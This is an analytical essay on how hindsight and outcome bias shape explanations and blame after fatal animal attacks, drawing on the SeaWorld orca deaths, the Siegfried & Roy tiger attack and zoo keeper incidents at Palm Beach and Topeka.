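After an attack, people tend to treat unusual details as causes. *Norm Theory* (Kahneman and Miller, 1986) proposed that people work out what is normal only after an event, by recalling similar events or imagining how this one could have gone differently. In an earlier experiment by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, readers learned that a man had died when a truck hit his car on the way home. In one version he had taken an unusual route, and in the other he had left work unusually early. When readers completed the sentence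 "if only...", they tended to change whichever detail was unusual, although neither had made a crash more likely. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people would rather remove an unlikely element from the past than insert one, probably because removing it is easier to imagine.

An investigator who asks what was different on the day of an attack is comparing that day with normal ones. The question is sensible, but it always has an answer, because every day differs from others in some way. The experimental support for this kind of explanation is also indirect. *The impact of past behaviour normality on regret* (2018) successfully repeated three classic experiments with 684 people, but they tested how much regret people associate with a bad outcome, not what they think caused it.

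A motive can connect details that would otherwise be separate. Nobody can ask an orca why it did something, and SeaWorld's training method discouraged guessing. According to the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's decision, SeaWorld's witnesses tried not to attribute emotions to the orcas but often described them as enjoying an activity or becoming frustrated. If an orca misses a signal, turns away and then lunges, calling it "frustrated" joins the three events into a single process.

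Witnesses' memories may also change to fit the story. Fischhoff and Beyth showed that people misremember their own predictions once they know what happened, and witnesses to an attack also read the news and talk to colleagues. A statement written within the hour is therefore better evidence than testimony given a year and a half later, even if the testimony is more detailed.

### The report on Keto

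Alexis Martínez died on 24 December 2009 at Loro Parque in Tenerife, during a training session with Keto, an orca owned by SeaWorld. Brian Rokeach, a SeaWorld supervisor whom another orca had pulled under in 2006, was directing from the stage. A SeaWorld employee who knew that Martínez was dead wrote the incident report, which Judge Ken Welsch quotes in the Commission's decision. Welsch says that when the quoted passage begins, Keto had already failed to perform several behaviours correctly and was floating at the surface with Martínez.

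The table lists the entries in order. The last column is a judgement about whether anyone would have thought the observation worth recording if Martínez had swum out safely.

| What the record contains | How it reads after the death | Notable if he had swum out? |
|---|---|---|
| Keto had performed several behaviours incorrectly | He was becoming frustrated | Probably not, since animals make mistakes in training |
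| He "appeared calm" | His calm was deceptive | No |
| He "did appear to position himself between" Martínez and the stage | He was blocking the way out | Probably not, since an orca floating beside a man has to be on one side of him |
| Martínez "waited for calmness" | Something was already wrong | No, since this was ordinary caution |
| Keto responded to an underwater tone calling him to the stage | His obedience meant nothing | No, except as a sign of good control |
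| Rokeach told Martínez to swim out | Martínez was now exposed | No |
| Keto "began leaning toward him" as he swam | The attack was starting | Possibly, as a remark afterwards |
| Rokeach tried "another hand target", a signal to come to his hand, and Keto "left control" | The last chance had gone | Yes |
| Keto pushed Martínez to the bottom with his snout | This was the attack | Yes |

Only the last two entries would clearly have mattered anyway, and by then the attack was beginning or under way. (A trainer who had worked with Keto might fill in the last column differently, and whoever fills it in now also knows the ending.)

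Some of the report's wording contains an interpretation. "Position himself" implies a purpose, while "was between Martínez and the stage" would have recorded the same observation without one. The report also describes Keto as calm and then describes Martínez waiting for him to become calm. Keto may have been less calm than he looked, or waiting for calmness may just have been the company's usual phrase for a pause.

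One reason to take Keto's position seriously doesn't depend on hindsight. Kasatka had also come up between Ken Peters and the stage before she attacked him in 1999, and SeaWorld wrote its report on that incident ten years before Martínez died. Two cases make the position worth watching for, but they don't show how often an orca floated between a trainer and the stage during the many swims that ended normally.

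The outcome also affects how people interpret the rescue attempt. Rokeach slapped the water and Keto ignored him. He tapped the food bucket and slapped again, and according to the report, it "appeared Keto responded" and came up for a breath. Then Keto went straight back to Martínez. Keto may have surfaced only because he needed air. If he had swum to the stage instead of returning to Martínez, the report would probably have credited the slap with saving Martínez.

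These facts support at least two stories. In one, Keto became steadily less cooperative, blocked the exit, leaned towards Martínez and attacked, which is close to Mike Scarpuzzi's explanation that minor occurrences had accumulated. In the other, Keto was calm and obeyed an important recall signal, then changed within seconds. The first story implies that someone could have stopped the session in time, while the second implies that being in the water was the only mistake that mattered. The report alone is not enough to tell which is true.

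### Hair or arm

A smaller dispute, over how Tilikum took hold of Dawn Brancheau, shows how much can depend on one detail. SeaWorld repeatedly stated in its brief that he grabbed her ponytail, but Welsch wrote that nobody had established this.

John Topoleski, the spotter, testified that he saw Brancheau get to her knees with both hands on her ponytail, unable to break free. According to *Conflicting Details of SeaWorld Death Emerge* by PETA, an animal rights group that campaigned against SeaWorld, he conceded that he did not see her hair in the orca's mouth. Fredy Herrera, a security guard and former police officer, wrote within an hour of her death that Tilikum had grabbed her arm. At the hearing he said he had seen her left arm go into the water but did not know whether Tilikum had hold of the arm or the hair. Safety News Alert's *SeaWorld tries to get OSHA fine thrown out* reported that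 witnesses for both versions were reluctant to say they were sure.

Tilikum is somewhat more likely to have seized her by the hair than by the arm. Someone whose arm is in an orca's mouth has little reason to hold her own ponytail with both hands, and a woman pulled in by her hair might well enter the water with an arm outstretched, which Herrera could have misread from across the pool. But he still worked for SeaWorld and had nothing obvious to gain by contradicting it, and he wrote his statement before the company's version was widely known. The injuries are unlikely to settle the matter, because Tilikum kept hold of her for some 45 minutes afterwards. A visitor's video might have helped, but the version shown at the hearing stopped just before he seized her, to protect her family's privacy.

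According to CBS News, Herrera's account that the orca grabbed Brancheau's arm helped the government's case, because an orca can reach an arm more easily than hair. Norm theory predicts that people will choose a detail like the ponytail as the cause, because it is easy to imagine Brancheau with her hair pinned up and still alive. She would also have lived if she had stood ten feet away, but lying on the slideout was a normal part of her job, so the theory predicts that people are less likely to choose that as the cause.

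Kelly Flaherty Clark testified that Tilikum had been around ponytails for 19 years, which makes it less likely that he grabbed Brancheau's hair because it was new to him. But this does not show that he grabbed Brancheau's arm instead. Trainers fed him and rubbed him down, so their arms must have been near his mouth just as regularly. After 19 years without an incident of either kind, both versions are surprising, and there is little reason to prefer one over the other.

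Accounts also differ on what happened just before the attack. In Welsch's account, Tilikum grabbed Brancheau instead of rolling over. Fox News reported Topoleski's testimony that Tilikum did roll over while Brancheau held his flipper, and that this was "nothing out of the ordinary". The two accounts may describe different moments. If Welsch's account is complete, an investigator can say that the attack began with a refusal, as Keto's session had. If Topoleski's is complete, Tilikum had just done what the exercise required.

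### Curiosity, play and predation

Witnesses at the hearing also disagreed about Tilikum's motive.

| Explanation | Who held it | Evidence offered | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity about floating hair | Jeffrey Andrews, SeaWorld's expert and a former trainer there | What the SeaWorld curator Chuck Tompkins had told him | Tompkins did not see the attack, and Flaherty Clark said Tilikum was used to hair |
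| Play, once Brancheau was in the water | Andrews | Tilikum had "a new object with which to play" | Tilikum would not let her go, which is also what a hunting orca would do |
| A pull that was not aggressive, then aggression | Tompkins | Tilikum held her under until she drowned | It divides one continuous act into two |
| Predation | David Duffus, the government's expert | Some 100 hunts he had watched in the wild, and the 1991 death of Keltie Byrne | Orcas are not known to prey on people in the wild |

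Andrews's account had the weakest basis. He had not spoken to eyewitnesses, read the autopsy report or reviewed the sheriff's file, and under cross-examination he admitted he did not know whether Tilikum was familiar with floating hair. Welsch gave Andrews's opinion no weight. The play theory has better support than Andrews gave it, because SeaWorld had long told new staff that Tilikum was slow to give objects back.

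According to Claims Journal, Tompkins testified that he did not consider the initial pull aggressive, but answered "Yes" when asked whether holding Brancheau underwater was. On that view, the orca's motive changed at about the point when the event became fatal. That may have happened, but someone who judged each part of the event by its result would reach the same conclusion.

Duffus had much more relevant experience of hunting. He wrote that wild orcas commonly seize prey from the shore, hold it underwater and shake it. His argument depends on the attack's resemblance to hunting, but a playing orca might also seize, hold and shake something. An investigator could try to choose between the two explanations by comparing the attack with film of Tilikum handling his toys and of wild orcas hunting, looking for movements that appear in only one. Welsch's decision describes no such comparison,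 and his ruling did not need one.

The motive each side attributed to Tilikum suited the remedy it preferred. Trainers could tie their hair back and carry on if he was curious about hair, but they had to stay away from him if he was hunting. There is some independent support for worrying about hair, from 13 years before Brancheau died. PETA's *SeaWorld Witness Bares Her Teeth* quotes a comment that nobody could guarantee that hair, clothing or objects would never be within an orca's reach. The comment comes from the report on a 1997 incident in Ohio, in which an orca pulled a trainer into the water by her sweatshirt.

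### Roy Horn and Montecore

Roy Horn, half of the illusionist duo Siegfried & Roy, survived his attack and could offer his own explanation. On 3 October 2003, his 59th birthday, a white tiger named Montecore knocked him down at the Mirage hotel in Las Vegas, bit his neck and dragged him offstage in front of 1,500 people. The attack left him partially paralysed and ended the show. Reports varied even on simple facts such as the tiger's weight. In a correction to *Attack by Tiger Not Accidental, Experts Say*, the Los Angeles Times acknowledged that it had given the weight as 300, 550 and 600 pounds. The duo's publicist and local animal control officials put it at about 380.

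Within a week, Horn's partner, Siegfried Fischbacher, who had been backstage during the attack, said on television that Horn had slipped and that the tiger had been trying to help him. A newspaper report of his account quoted experts on big cats who dismissed it. Jonathan Kraft, who ran an animal charity in Arizona, said the tiger had given Horn "a typical killing bite", and the animal behaviourist Louis Dorfman blamed stress.

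In a 2014 television interview, Horn said that he had needed help because he had suffered a stroke and passed out, and that the worried tiger had carried him off by the neck as a mother carries a cub. He also said that the bite had relieved the pressure in his brain and saved his life. But in October 2003, Fischbacher had confirmed to the Associated Press that the stroke came *after* the attack. Horn's account makes the stroke the reason for the tiger's behaviour instead of an injury that the tiger caused. *The Improbable Rise and Savage Fall of Siegfried & Roy*, a 2022 magazine article, reports that Melody Hitzhusen, who looked after the duo's animals, also believes that the stroke came first, because Horn "was not right" that night. That is possible, but the bite damaged an artery that supplied his brain, which is enough to explain a stroke afterwards.

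Chris Lawrence, a handler who was onstage during the attack, gave a third account in 2019. He said that Montecore wandered off his mark and that Horn, instead of walking him in a circle as usual, steered him back with an arm, which left the tiger's face against Horn's midriff. Lawrence said this "fed into confusion and rebellion" (Global News, *Siegfried & Roy animal handler alleges 15-year cover-up in tiger attack*). According to him, the tiger's ears went up, his whiskers spread and his pupils widened. Montecore took hold of Horn's sleeve, Horn tapped him on the nose with the microphone, and the tiger attacked when Horn backed away.

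Lawrence had reasons to see the attack differently from his former employers. He had post-traumatic stress disorder, and he wanted to counter a planned film about the duo on which they were consultants, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Siegfried and Roy's handler disputes version of 2003 tiger attack* (2019). He also blamed himself for persuading Horn to use Montecore that night instead of a cub. When an interviewer asked Fischbacher about Lawrence, he replied that "he had problems with his life anyway" (Las Vegas Review-Journal, *Siegfried and Roy dismiss trainer's account of tiger attack*, 2019), which did not address anything Lawrence had said about the tiger.

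Lawrence was also "positive" that Horn's declining contact with the cats was a key factor, but this claim is weaker than his description of the attack. By his own account, the decline had gone on for several years, during which Montecore kept performing without hurting anyone. Less contact might have made an attack more likely at some point, but it cannot explain why one happened that night.

The US Department of Agriculture investigated the attack and produced a 233-page file. Its investigators considered possible causes including a woman with a beehive hairdo, a scent sprayed to upset the tiger, and terrorism. According to CBS News' *Roy Horn Tiger Mauling Case Closed*, a spokesman for the hotel's owner said the company had wanted the authorities to look for a deliberate distraction because the tiger had performed 2,000 times without incident. Horn had falsely told the audience that it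 was Montecore's first time on stage, because he liked each crowd to think its night was special. A spectator who believed him could have wrongly blamed the attack on the tiger's inexperience.

The Advocate's *Roy Horn tiger attack remains a mystery* (2005) reports that the inquiry established that the tiger, Montecore, did attack Horn. A vet who examined Montecore afterwards found that he appeared normal, and his keepers had fed him on schedule. The investigators found no proof that a hairdo or a scent set him off, could not determine what did, and never concluded that he was trying to help. They did find that the show had no barrier between the cats and the audience, which was a failing whatever the tiger's motive.

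The file had serious gaps. CBS News' *Tiger Attack Video Under Wraps* reported that the show's producer refused to hand over its video despite two subpoenas. After Nevada's senators threatened legislation, the department settled for watching the footage without keeping a copy, according to Fox News' *Senator Blocks Pursuit of Horn Tiger Mauling Video*. The file also had no statement from Lawrence, who says he gave one to his superiors and that the duo's lawyers told the handlers not to talk to investigators.

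### *Blackfish*

Gabriela Cowperthwaite's documentary *Blackfish* (2013) arranges Tilikum's whole life the way the report on Keto arranges a few minutes. It opens with emergency calls about Brancheau's death, then goes back to the capture of young orcas, Tilikum's confinement at Sealand of the Pacific, where other orcas attacked him, and the death of Keltie Byrne. It also includes the attacks on Peters and Martínez, and interviews with former SeaWorld trainers. Because the viewer already knows about Brancheau's death, each episode looks like a step towards it. The film's explanation is that captivity made Tilikum dangerous.

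Most of these events are well documented, and some are stronger evidence than the film's form suggests, because people thought them important at the time. PETA's account of the hearing mentions a report on an earlier show in which Tilikum swam in circles and "thrashed" towards a trainer when called back. But a story about one orca cannot show that his early life caused the killing. SeaWorld owned other orcas that had been captured young or separated from their families, and most never killed anyone. A fair test would compare orcas with different histories, but there have been so few deaths that it would be hard to learn much from it.

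The film's supporters can reply that captive orcas have killed people and wild ones are not known to have done so. The comparison is relevant, but people rarely work within reach of wild orcas, so some of the difference must come from exposure.

SeaWorld had declined to be interviewed for the film. When the film came out, the company told critics that it was misleading and exploited Brancheau's death. SeaWorld also objected that the film left out its work rescuing animals, which is a fair complaint about selection but has little bearing on why Tilikum killed her. The company's explanation was that he had not attacked Brancheau but had become interested in the novelty of her ponytail. Welsch had already declined to accept the ponytail account as fact, and SeaWorld's curator had sworn that ponytails were not new to Tilikum.

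### When the coherent story is true

Some neat accounts of an attack are true. An agitated tiger may well miss its mark, resist correction, grab a sleeve and then bite. These details fit together because agitation caused them all. An investigator who treated them as unrelated would be making as bad a mistake as one who saw a pattern in coincidences.

Coherence is weak evidence when the storyteller can choose the details. Its likelihood ratio is close to 1, because a storyteller who selects skilfully from a long record will produce a coherent story whether or not it is true. Better evidence comes from things the storyteller could not choose or alter.

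The most useful evidence is what people said and did before the attack. Horn asked Montecore "What is wrong?" over the microphone, in front of the audience. Rokeach gave Keto another hand target when he leaned towards Martínez. Hindsight cannot explain these reactions, because both men had noticed something before they knew the outcome, but neither action shows that they expected an attack. Lawrence thought of stepping in when the tiger wandered off, but hesitated because the duo had rebuked handlers for letting the audience see them.

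Agreement between witnesses counts for more if they did not get their information from each other. Andrews's belief about the hair came from Tompkins, so it added no further evidence. By contrast, The Hollywood Reporter's *The Tiger and the Tragic Trick* (2019) found that a summary by the hotel's security staff, in the federal file for years, broadly matched Lawrence's description of events. The file also contained dozens of conflicting accounts, and the magazine presents the steering error as missing from earlier accounts. The security summary is therefore stronger evidence for the order of events than for Lawrence's explanation of them.

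How the animal behaved on uneventful days also matters. Lawrence told The Hollywood Reporter that other cats occasionally departed from the routine but that Montecore was "automatic" in this part of the show. If Montecore had never left his mark in 2,000 performances, he probably did so less than about once in 700 shows, and his wandering off was an unusually strong sign that something was wrong. But Lawrence was relying on his memory after 15 years, and a log or recordings of ordinary shows would be much better evidence.

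Finally, an investigator can look for a fact that one story requires and another rules out. If Horn collapsed from a stroke and the tiger came to his aid, he must have fallen on his own. The department's investigators watched the footage and reported that the tiger knocked him down. This is strong evidence against the rescue story, though Horn could still have been unwell beforehand. The same footage should show whether he walked Montecore in a circle or turned him with his arm.

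## Blaming the handler

The handler's conduct is usually the easiest part of an attack to criticise. Nobody can question the animal, and a handler who has died cannot explain what she was doing. Judge Ken Welsch thought SeaWorld had gone further and reasoned in a way that blamed the trainer every time.

### SeaWorld's closed reasoning

SeaWorld's incident report form had a yes-or-no question for the park's curator: "Did the Act(s) of the employee contribute to this accident?" In 1998, a commenter at the California park complained that the question was pointless because SeaWorld conditioned every aspect of its orcas' behaviour, so its staff must have contributed whenever that behaviour broke down. The commenter also remembered an agreement to drop the question "since the answer is always yes". Three supervisors signed off on the comments, including Jeff Andrews, almost certainly the man who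 later testified as SeaWorld's expert on the death of Dawn Brancheau.

Welsch quoted the remark in his decision for the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission and set out the reasoning he saw behind it:

1. SeaWorld conditions all of an orca's behaviour, so all of it is predictable.
2. Any unwanted behaviour must therefore follow a precursor that a trained person can recognise.
3. SeaWorld teaches its trainers to recognise precursors.
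4. If an orca does something unwanted, the trainer must have missed a precursor.

He called this a "closed system", in which every injury would be traceable to human error and none could be evidence that the conditioning was inadequate.

No event could count against this reasoning, because an orca's good behaviour was taken as a sign that the conditioning had worked and its bad behaviour as a sign that the trainer had made a mistake. To explain why orcas had ignored recall signals, the curator Kelly Flaherty Clark testified that human nature had led some trainers to slap the water "inappropriately". SeaWorld's witnesses also blamed Alexis Martínez for the behaviour of the orca that killed him in Tenerife. Chuck Tompkins testified that the company knew what had caused an incident "999.999 percent of the time", presumably meaning 99.999, and could stop it from happening again. People who are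 surprised by events but can explain almost all of them afterwards should be suspicious of their explanations.

The form could not show how often trainers made mistakes. If reviewers circle "yes" after every incident, 100 reports will contain 100 findings of employee error, whether trainers erred in 90 of them or in 10. The finding therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1, meaning it is equally likely whether or not the trainer erred.

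The assumption is still somewhat useful as a working rule. A trainer who assumes that her own signals caused a lapse will check them, while one who blames the orca's mood may learn nothing. The 1998 commenter wrote that "we do contribute", which could refer to everyone who had trained the animal, not only the person beside the pool. The habit of looking for human error is useful, but it is not proof that someone made one.

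Welsch also overstated how consistently the managers applied this reasoning when he wrote that superiors would "always find the trainer did something wrong". In about six of the 14 comments he quoted, managers plainly criticise a trainer, and in two more they imply criticism with advice such as never to get too comfortable. In the other six, they suggest changes to the training, ask whether certain orcas need restrictions, or admit that the recall signals had failed. But he chose these comments to show that SeaWorld knew of the danger, so they may underrepresent the blame in the full set.

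Some of the criticism was fair. Two comments from October 1995 fault trainers for staying in the water after an orca had already shown aggression, which the trainers knew at the time. These comments are compatible with the later criticism of trainers who, in 1999, ended a show early, because a trainer can get out of the water and continue the show. However, she would have to choose that option within seconds. One commenter on a 2002 incident acknowledged the reviewers' advantage, writing that "Hindsight is always 20/20".

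### Brancheau's alleged mistake

SeaWorld's employees testified that Brancheau followed every protocol and that Tilikum gave no precursor. If they were right, an orca had attacked without a warning or a mistake by the trainer, which contradicts the reasoning that every attack involves one or the other. Flaherty Clark also conceded that orcas sometimes do what they want to do.

Andrews revived this reasoning in his report for the hearing. He wrote that the only thing that led to the event was "a mistake made by Ms. Brancheau" in letting her long hair float within Tilikum's reach, although nobody had established that Tilikum grabbed her hair. He concluded that trainers could safely return to close contact, including swimming with the orcas, under the controls in place before she died. That conclusion follows easily if one trainer's mistake was the whole cause.

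Letting Brancheau's hair float could have been a mistake even if no protocol forbade it, so the employees and Andrews could both be right. But if Flaherty Clark was right that Tilikum was used to ponytails, Brancheau was doing what her colleagues had always done, and Andrews's only reason for calling it her mistake was the attack that followed. Someone could have objected to loose hair before the attack, but the objection would have applied to the whole team.

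### Misreading an animal and breaking a rule

A handler misreads an animal if she fails to notice, or wrongly dismisses, a sign that it is about to attack. To decide whether she did, a reviewer has to imagine how an ambiguous movement looked to her, and knowing the outcome distorts this kind of judgment. It is easier to establish that she broke a procedural rule. In August 2002, a SeaWorld manager wrote that a trainer had broken a basic rule by interacting with an orca without a spotter. Whether a spotter was present did not depend on what the orca did afterwards.

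Hindsight can still affect how reviewers use rules. Some instructions look like rules but depend on judgment, such as "Never take your eyes off your animal!" and the advice not to get too comfortable. After any attack, a reviewer can conclude that the trainer was too comfortable. An investigator who goes through a long manual after an attack also has a good chance of finding a breach that had nothing to do with it. If the manual contains 50 rules and a conscientious keeper follows each of them on 99 days out of 100, she will break at least one on about 40 per cent of days, assuming her lapses are independent.

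Sometimes the employer has no adequate safety rules for the handler to follow. After a jaguar killed an employee at Denver Zoo in 2007, OSHA cited the zoo for failing to provide appropriate protocols against accidental contact with dangerous animals, according to EHS Today's *OSHA Takes a Bite Out of the Denver Zoological Foundation* (2007). In other cases, the handler is injured while doing a task in the usual way. In 2008, a tiger at the Palm Beach Zoo in Florida bit a keeper's fingertip while she was training it to take food from her open palm. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Commission* quotes an investigator who called the bite "an accident by the victim" but added that hand feeding had proved to be a hazard. The zoo had to stop hand feeding while it reviewed the practice.

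### Stacey Konwiser

Eight years later, a tiger at the same zoo killed Stacey Konwiser, 37, the lead tiger keeper. On 15 April 2016, she went into the night house, where the tigers ate and slept out of public view, to prepare for a presentation. A male Malayan tiger named Hati attacked her in one of the rooms. Nobody saw how the attack began, and the cameras were off because the zoo used them only to watch cubs.

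The zoo's account changed within a week. On the day of the attack, its spokeswoman, Naki Carter, said that Konwiser had "absolutely" not done anything out of the ordinary and that the procedure "was done every single day", according to CNN (2016). The following Friday, the zoo's president, Andrew Aiken, said that she had broken its rules by entering an area "clearly designated as accessible by a tiger". In answers prepared for journalists, the zoo described her as "fully aware of the presence of a tiger" and asked why she had gone in. It also claimed that she had secured a tiger in that part of the night house and then gone in herself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Florida zoo says keeper killed by tiger broke safety rules* (2016).

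Carter may have meant only that keepers went into the night house every day, which would fit Aiken's statement. More likely, she spoke before anyone had worked out what had happened. In that case, her first statement shows little except that the zoo initially had no reason to think its keeper had done anything unusual.

The zoo was right that Konwiser broke its rules. The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission found that a sign showed an animal had access to the room and that all the gates worked properly. Local 10's *Woman killed in Palm Beach Zoo tiger attack didn't have pepper spray* (2016) adds that she was not carrying the spray the zoo required for self-defence. According to Orlando Weekly (2016), she had not told colleagues she was going in. The US Department of Agriculture had already found, in a one-page report, that she did not follow safety procedures. It added that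 following them would have spared the tiger the stress of a tranquilliser dart, according to an Associated Press story that WSVN published.

These findings do not show that she knew Hati was in the room. The tiger had three possible ways into it, according to WPTV's *FWC issues final report on deadly tiger attack at the Palm Beach*, so he could have been elsewhere when she looked. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Autopsy report details zookeeper’s last moments before fatal tiger attack* reported that a medical examiner's investigator had noted a box in the room large enough to block her view of him. The examiner questioned whether she knew he was there. The sign is good evidence that she could have known a tiger had access, particularly if she had put it up herself, but the zoo had no witness or film to support the claim that she was "fully aware".

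The state investigators were more careful. They listed the broken rules and wrote that "it is unknown why" she went in. A colleague was unsure but told the police that she might have been cleaning, according to WPTV's *West Palm Beach police release tiger attack report*. Her uncle, Jeff Miller, told reporters that he questioned Aiken's account and wanted further investigation. He had not yet seen the state's final report, which did not explain why she had entered the room.

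News reports also mentioned that Konwiser had resigned eight days earlier, took medication to prevent migraines and had tattoos of tiger paw prints, and that Hati was her favourite tiger. Readers could use these details to explain the attack, for example by supposing that she was distracted, unwell or too fond of the animal. No investigator linked any of them to the attack, and nobody would have thought them relevant if she had come out of the night house unharmed.

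In October 2016, OSHA reported that employees were exposed to attacks if they entered an area that tigers might occupy without first confirming that every access point was closed and locked. It issued no citation but made eight recommendations, including teams of two for moving tigers, indicators showing which doors were open, and video monitoring. The zoo, which had by then adopted many of these measures, replied that it did not believe any of them "played a role in the accident" (WPTV's *Palm Beach Zoo responds to OSHA tiger attack report*). It presumably meant that their absence had not caused the death. That is hard to accept for the two-person teams, since a colleague might have noticed the sign or the tiger. The zoo itself had introduced such teams as an interim measure after Konwiser died.

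### How often the same lapse had done no harm

The state's findings establish what Konwiser did on one day, but not whether she or her colleagues had done the same before. The answer affects how to interpret her error. A keeper who entered a tiger's room without checking properly would come to no harm if the tiger happened to be somewhere else, and she might not even notice her mistake.

Dave Salmoni, a television presenter and expert on large predators, told CNN that a keeper trusted with the keys must have "a history of perfect gate-locking procedure". The fact that a keeper has never been attacked does not prove that she has such a history. If the tiger is in the room one in ten times that she forgets to check, then on average nine out of ten lapses will not put her in the room with it.

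A death is also weaker evidence of carelessness than it seems. Suppose that 1 in 20 keepers doing the same work is careless, and that a careless keeper is ten times as likely as a careful one to make a fatal mistake. There are 19 careful keepers for each careless one, so the probability that a keeper who dies this way was careless is 10 in 29, or about 34 per cent. These numbers are invented, but whenever careful keepers greatly outnumber careless ones, careful keepers will make many of the fatal mistakes.

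Investigators can sometimes find out whether a risky practice was routine. James Laurita, who co-founded an elephant refuge in Maine and managed its elephants, was found dead in their compound in 2014 with a crushed chest. OSHA established that he had routinely gone in to work with them. At Palm Beach, the cameras were off on ordinary days as well as on the day of the attack. OSHA recommended periodically reviewing video to check whether keepers followed procedures, which would have shown what they routinely did. It also advised the zoo to stop keepers from using the animals' doors to reach adjoining areas. OSHA may have seen or heard of keepers doing this, but it did not say so in the published recommendation.

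The same question applies to the pepper spray. If Konwiser's colleagues usually wore it, going without it was unusual. If they often left it behind, the breach is better evidence of the zoo's habits than of hers. Either way, nobody has shown that the spray would have saved her from a tiger that broke her neck.

### The keeper at Topeka

On 20 April 2019, Kristyn Hayden-Ortega went into the outdoor tiger enclosure at the Topeka Zoo in Kansas to clean it. She had not locked Sanjiv, a seven-year-old Sumatran tiger, indoors. She had taken only a few steps when she saw him coming and turned back towards the gate, but he caught her from behind. Three colleagues lured him away with meat, and she survived with wounds to her head, neck and back.

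According to Claims Journal, the zoo said in its report that its protocols had prevented attacks for decades and that a staff member had "omitted the crucial step" of locking the tiger in. This finding leaves little room for hindsight bias, because locking the door was a definite step and witnesses had seen the tiger, Sanjiv, moving freely between the indoor and outdoor areas before the staff member arrived. The claim about previous decades is less secure, because nobody would have noticed an unlocked door if the tiger had stayed inside.

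Topeka called the lapse an example of human error that it needed to guard against. A second employee already had to check the locks and the animals' location before anyone entered an elephant or ape enclosure, and the zoo extended this rule to all carnivores. It also decided to build safety entrances and considered fitting two locks with different keys to each dangerous door, so that nobody could open one alone.

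The two keepers made similar errors, as far as anyone can tell, and both were experienced. Hayden-Ortega had worked at the zoo since 2001. The experiments on outcome bias suggest that people would judge Konwiser more harshly because she died. These two cases cannot test that, since the zoos, the evidence and the public attention all differed. Hayden-Ortega survived and could give her own account of the attack, which she did in Good Morning America's *Zookeeper describes attack by tiger* (2020).

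### Experiments on blame

Psychologists studied this tendency long before the recent work on medical incidents. In 1966, Elaine Walster published an experiment in which participants heard about a young man whose parked car had rolled down a hill. His conduct was the same in every version, but the damage ranged from trivial to serious. Participants held him more responsible when the damage was serious. Walster suggested that people find it frightening to think that a serious accident happened by chance, because the same thing could happen to them. Blaming somebody, she suggested, lets them believe they can avoid the danger by behaving better.

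Later studies gave mixed results, and Walster failed to repeat her finding in 1967. Kelly Shaver, who also found no effect in 1970, proposed that people who see themselves as similar to the person in the accident prefer to blame chance, because they would want to avoid blame if they had a similar accident. Jerry Burger reviewed 22 studies in 1981 and found only weak support for Walster's overall effect, but some support for Shaver's idea. In 2000, Jennifer Robbennolt combined 75 studies and found that people do assign more responsibility when the outcome is worse, though the effect is small, as it was in Lea and colleagues' experiment on patient safety.

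If Shaver was right, other keepers should be slower than the public to blame a keeper who dies. SeaWorld's trainers defended Brancheau, but they were also defending their own routines and their employer. Andrews blamed her even though he had been a SeaWorld trainer for 16 years. The case does little to support or refute the idea.

Walster's participants judged the owner of a car, who was not really a victim. In 1985, Ronnie Janoff-Bulman, Christine Timko and Linda Carli studied hindsight and the blaming of victims. Participants read an account of a woman's encounter with a man that ended either in rape or without harm. Those who read the rape ending thought it more likely and were more critical of the woman's behaviour, which was the same in both versions. They seemed to criticise her partly because they believed she could have foreseen the attack.

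This resembles deciding that a trainer's ponytail or position was reckless after learning that she died. The comparison has limits, because attitudes towards women and sexual assault affect how people judge a rape victim, and because a rapist, unlike a tiger, is guilty of a crime. Palm Beach Zoo said of its tiger Hati that "There has never been blame, nor will there ever be blame" (New Times Broward-Palm Beach's *Palm Beach Zoo*). That is a reasonable attitude to a tiger, but it leaves people who want to blame someone with only the keeper and the zoo. Blame might therefore fall more heavily on the victim after an animal attack than after a crime, though nobody seems to have tested this.

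### When the handler did make a mistake

Handlers' mistakes sometimes cause attacks, and an investigator who refuses to say so for fear of blaming the victim will get the explanation wrong. At Palm Beach, the finding that the gates worked showed that the zoo did not have a faulty door that might kill another keeper. At Topeka, the zoo could design a second check only because it knew which step its keeper had missed. Colleagues also need to know that long experience does not prevent such lapses.

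The evidence for an alleged mistake is strongest when the rule existed beforehand, something other than the attack shows that the handler broke it, and following it would have prevented the harm. The cases differ on all of these points:

| Alleged mistake | Was there a rule beforehand? | Evidence other than the attack | Would following it have prevented the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeaWorld trainer worked without a spotter, 2002 | Yes | No spotter was present | Unclear, since Brancheau's spotter could not save her |
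| Konwiser entered a room open to a tiger | Yes | The sign on the door | Yes |
| Konwiser carried no pepper spray | Yes | She had none with her | Unclear |
| Hayden-Ortega did not lock the tiger in | Yes | Witnesses saw him moving in and out | Yes |
| Brancheau let her hair float near Tilikum | SeaWorld's staff said she broke none | None that it was unusual | Only if he seized her by the hair |

By this standard, Konwiser's entry and Hayden-Ortega's omission were real errors, but the case against Brancheau is very weak. The blame a handler deserves for a real error also depends on whether it was deliberate. Forgetting a lock is different from deciding to ignore one, and the state could not tell which, if either, happened at Palm Beach.

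Better equipment can prevent some of these errors, but perhaps not all. Zoo Miami already used teams of two when OSHA recommended them for Palm Beach, but its spokesman, Ron Magill, doubted that some of the other measures, such as operating every door from one place, were practical (WPTV). Where keepers still have to check by hand that a tiger is shut away, their colleagues need to hear about missed checks, including those that did no harm because the tiger was elsewhere. Keepers are more likely to report missed checks if they do not expect a review like the one SeaWorld's trainers received.

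## Blaming the institution

A keeper who misses a check makes a single error, but her employer decides who does the checks, what happens when one fails and whether anyone has to go near the animal at all. Someone can therefore excuse the keeper completely and still blame the institution.

### What the institution could see

The charge against SeaWorld is that it had 22 years of incident reports from all its parks, while each trainer saw only her own sessions, and that it could have ended close contact at any time because it decided which orcas trainers could touch and where. On this view, the company also had a motive to treat each incident as a one-off, since it sold tickets to shows built around that contact. Managers could be almost certain from the company's own injury count that an orca would hurt somebody within five years, even though a trainer could not know whether one would attack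 on a given afternoon.

Coyne makes a similar charge against US zoos, linking many attacks and escapes to unsafe procedures and poorly secured enclosures that the zoos had largely designed at their own discretion. Outsiders are badly placed to notice a pattern, and the zoo may be the only body that knows how often its animals have escaped. In 2010, government auditors found that the Department of Agriculture did not require zoos to report escapes, even when the animal attacked someone. The department's inspectors also did not consistently identify safety problems.

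The objection is that people find this pattern after the death too. By then the critic knows which feature to pick, but a manager beforehand could sort 100 reports by orca, trainer, park, time of day, type of show and many other features, at least one of which is likely to look alarming by chance.

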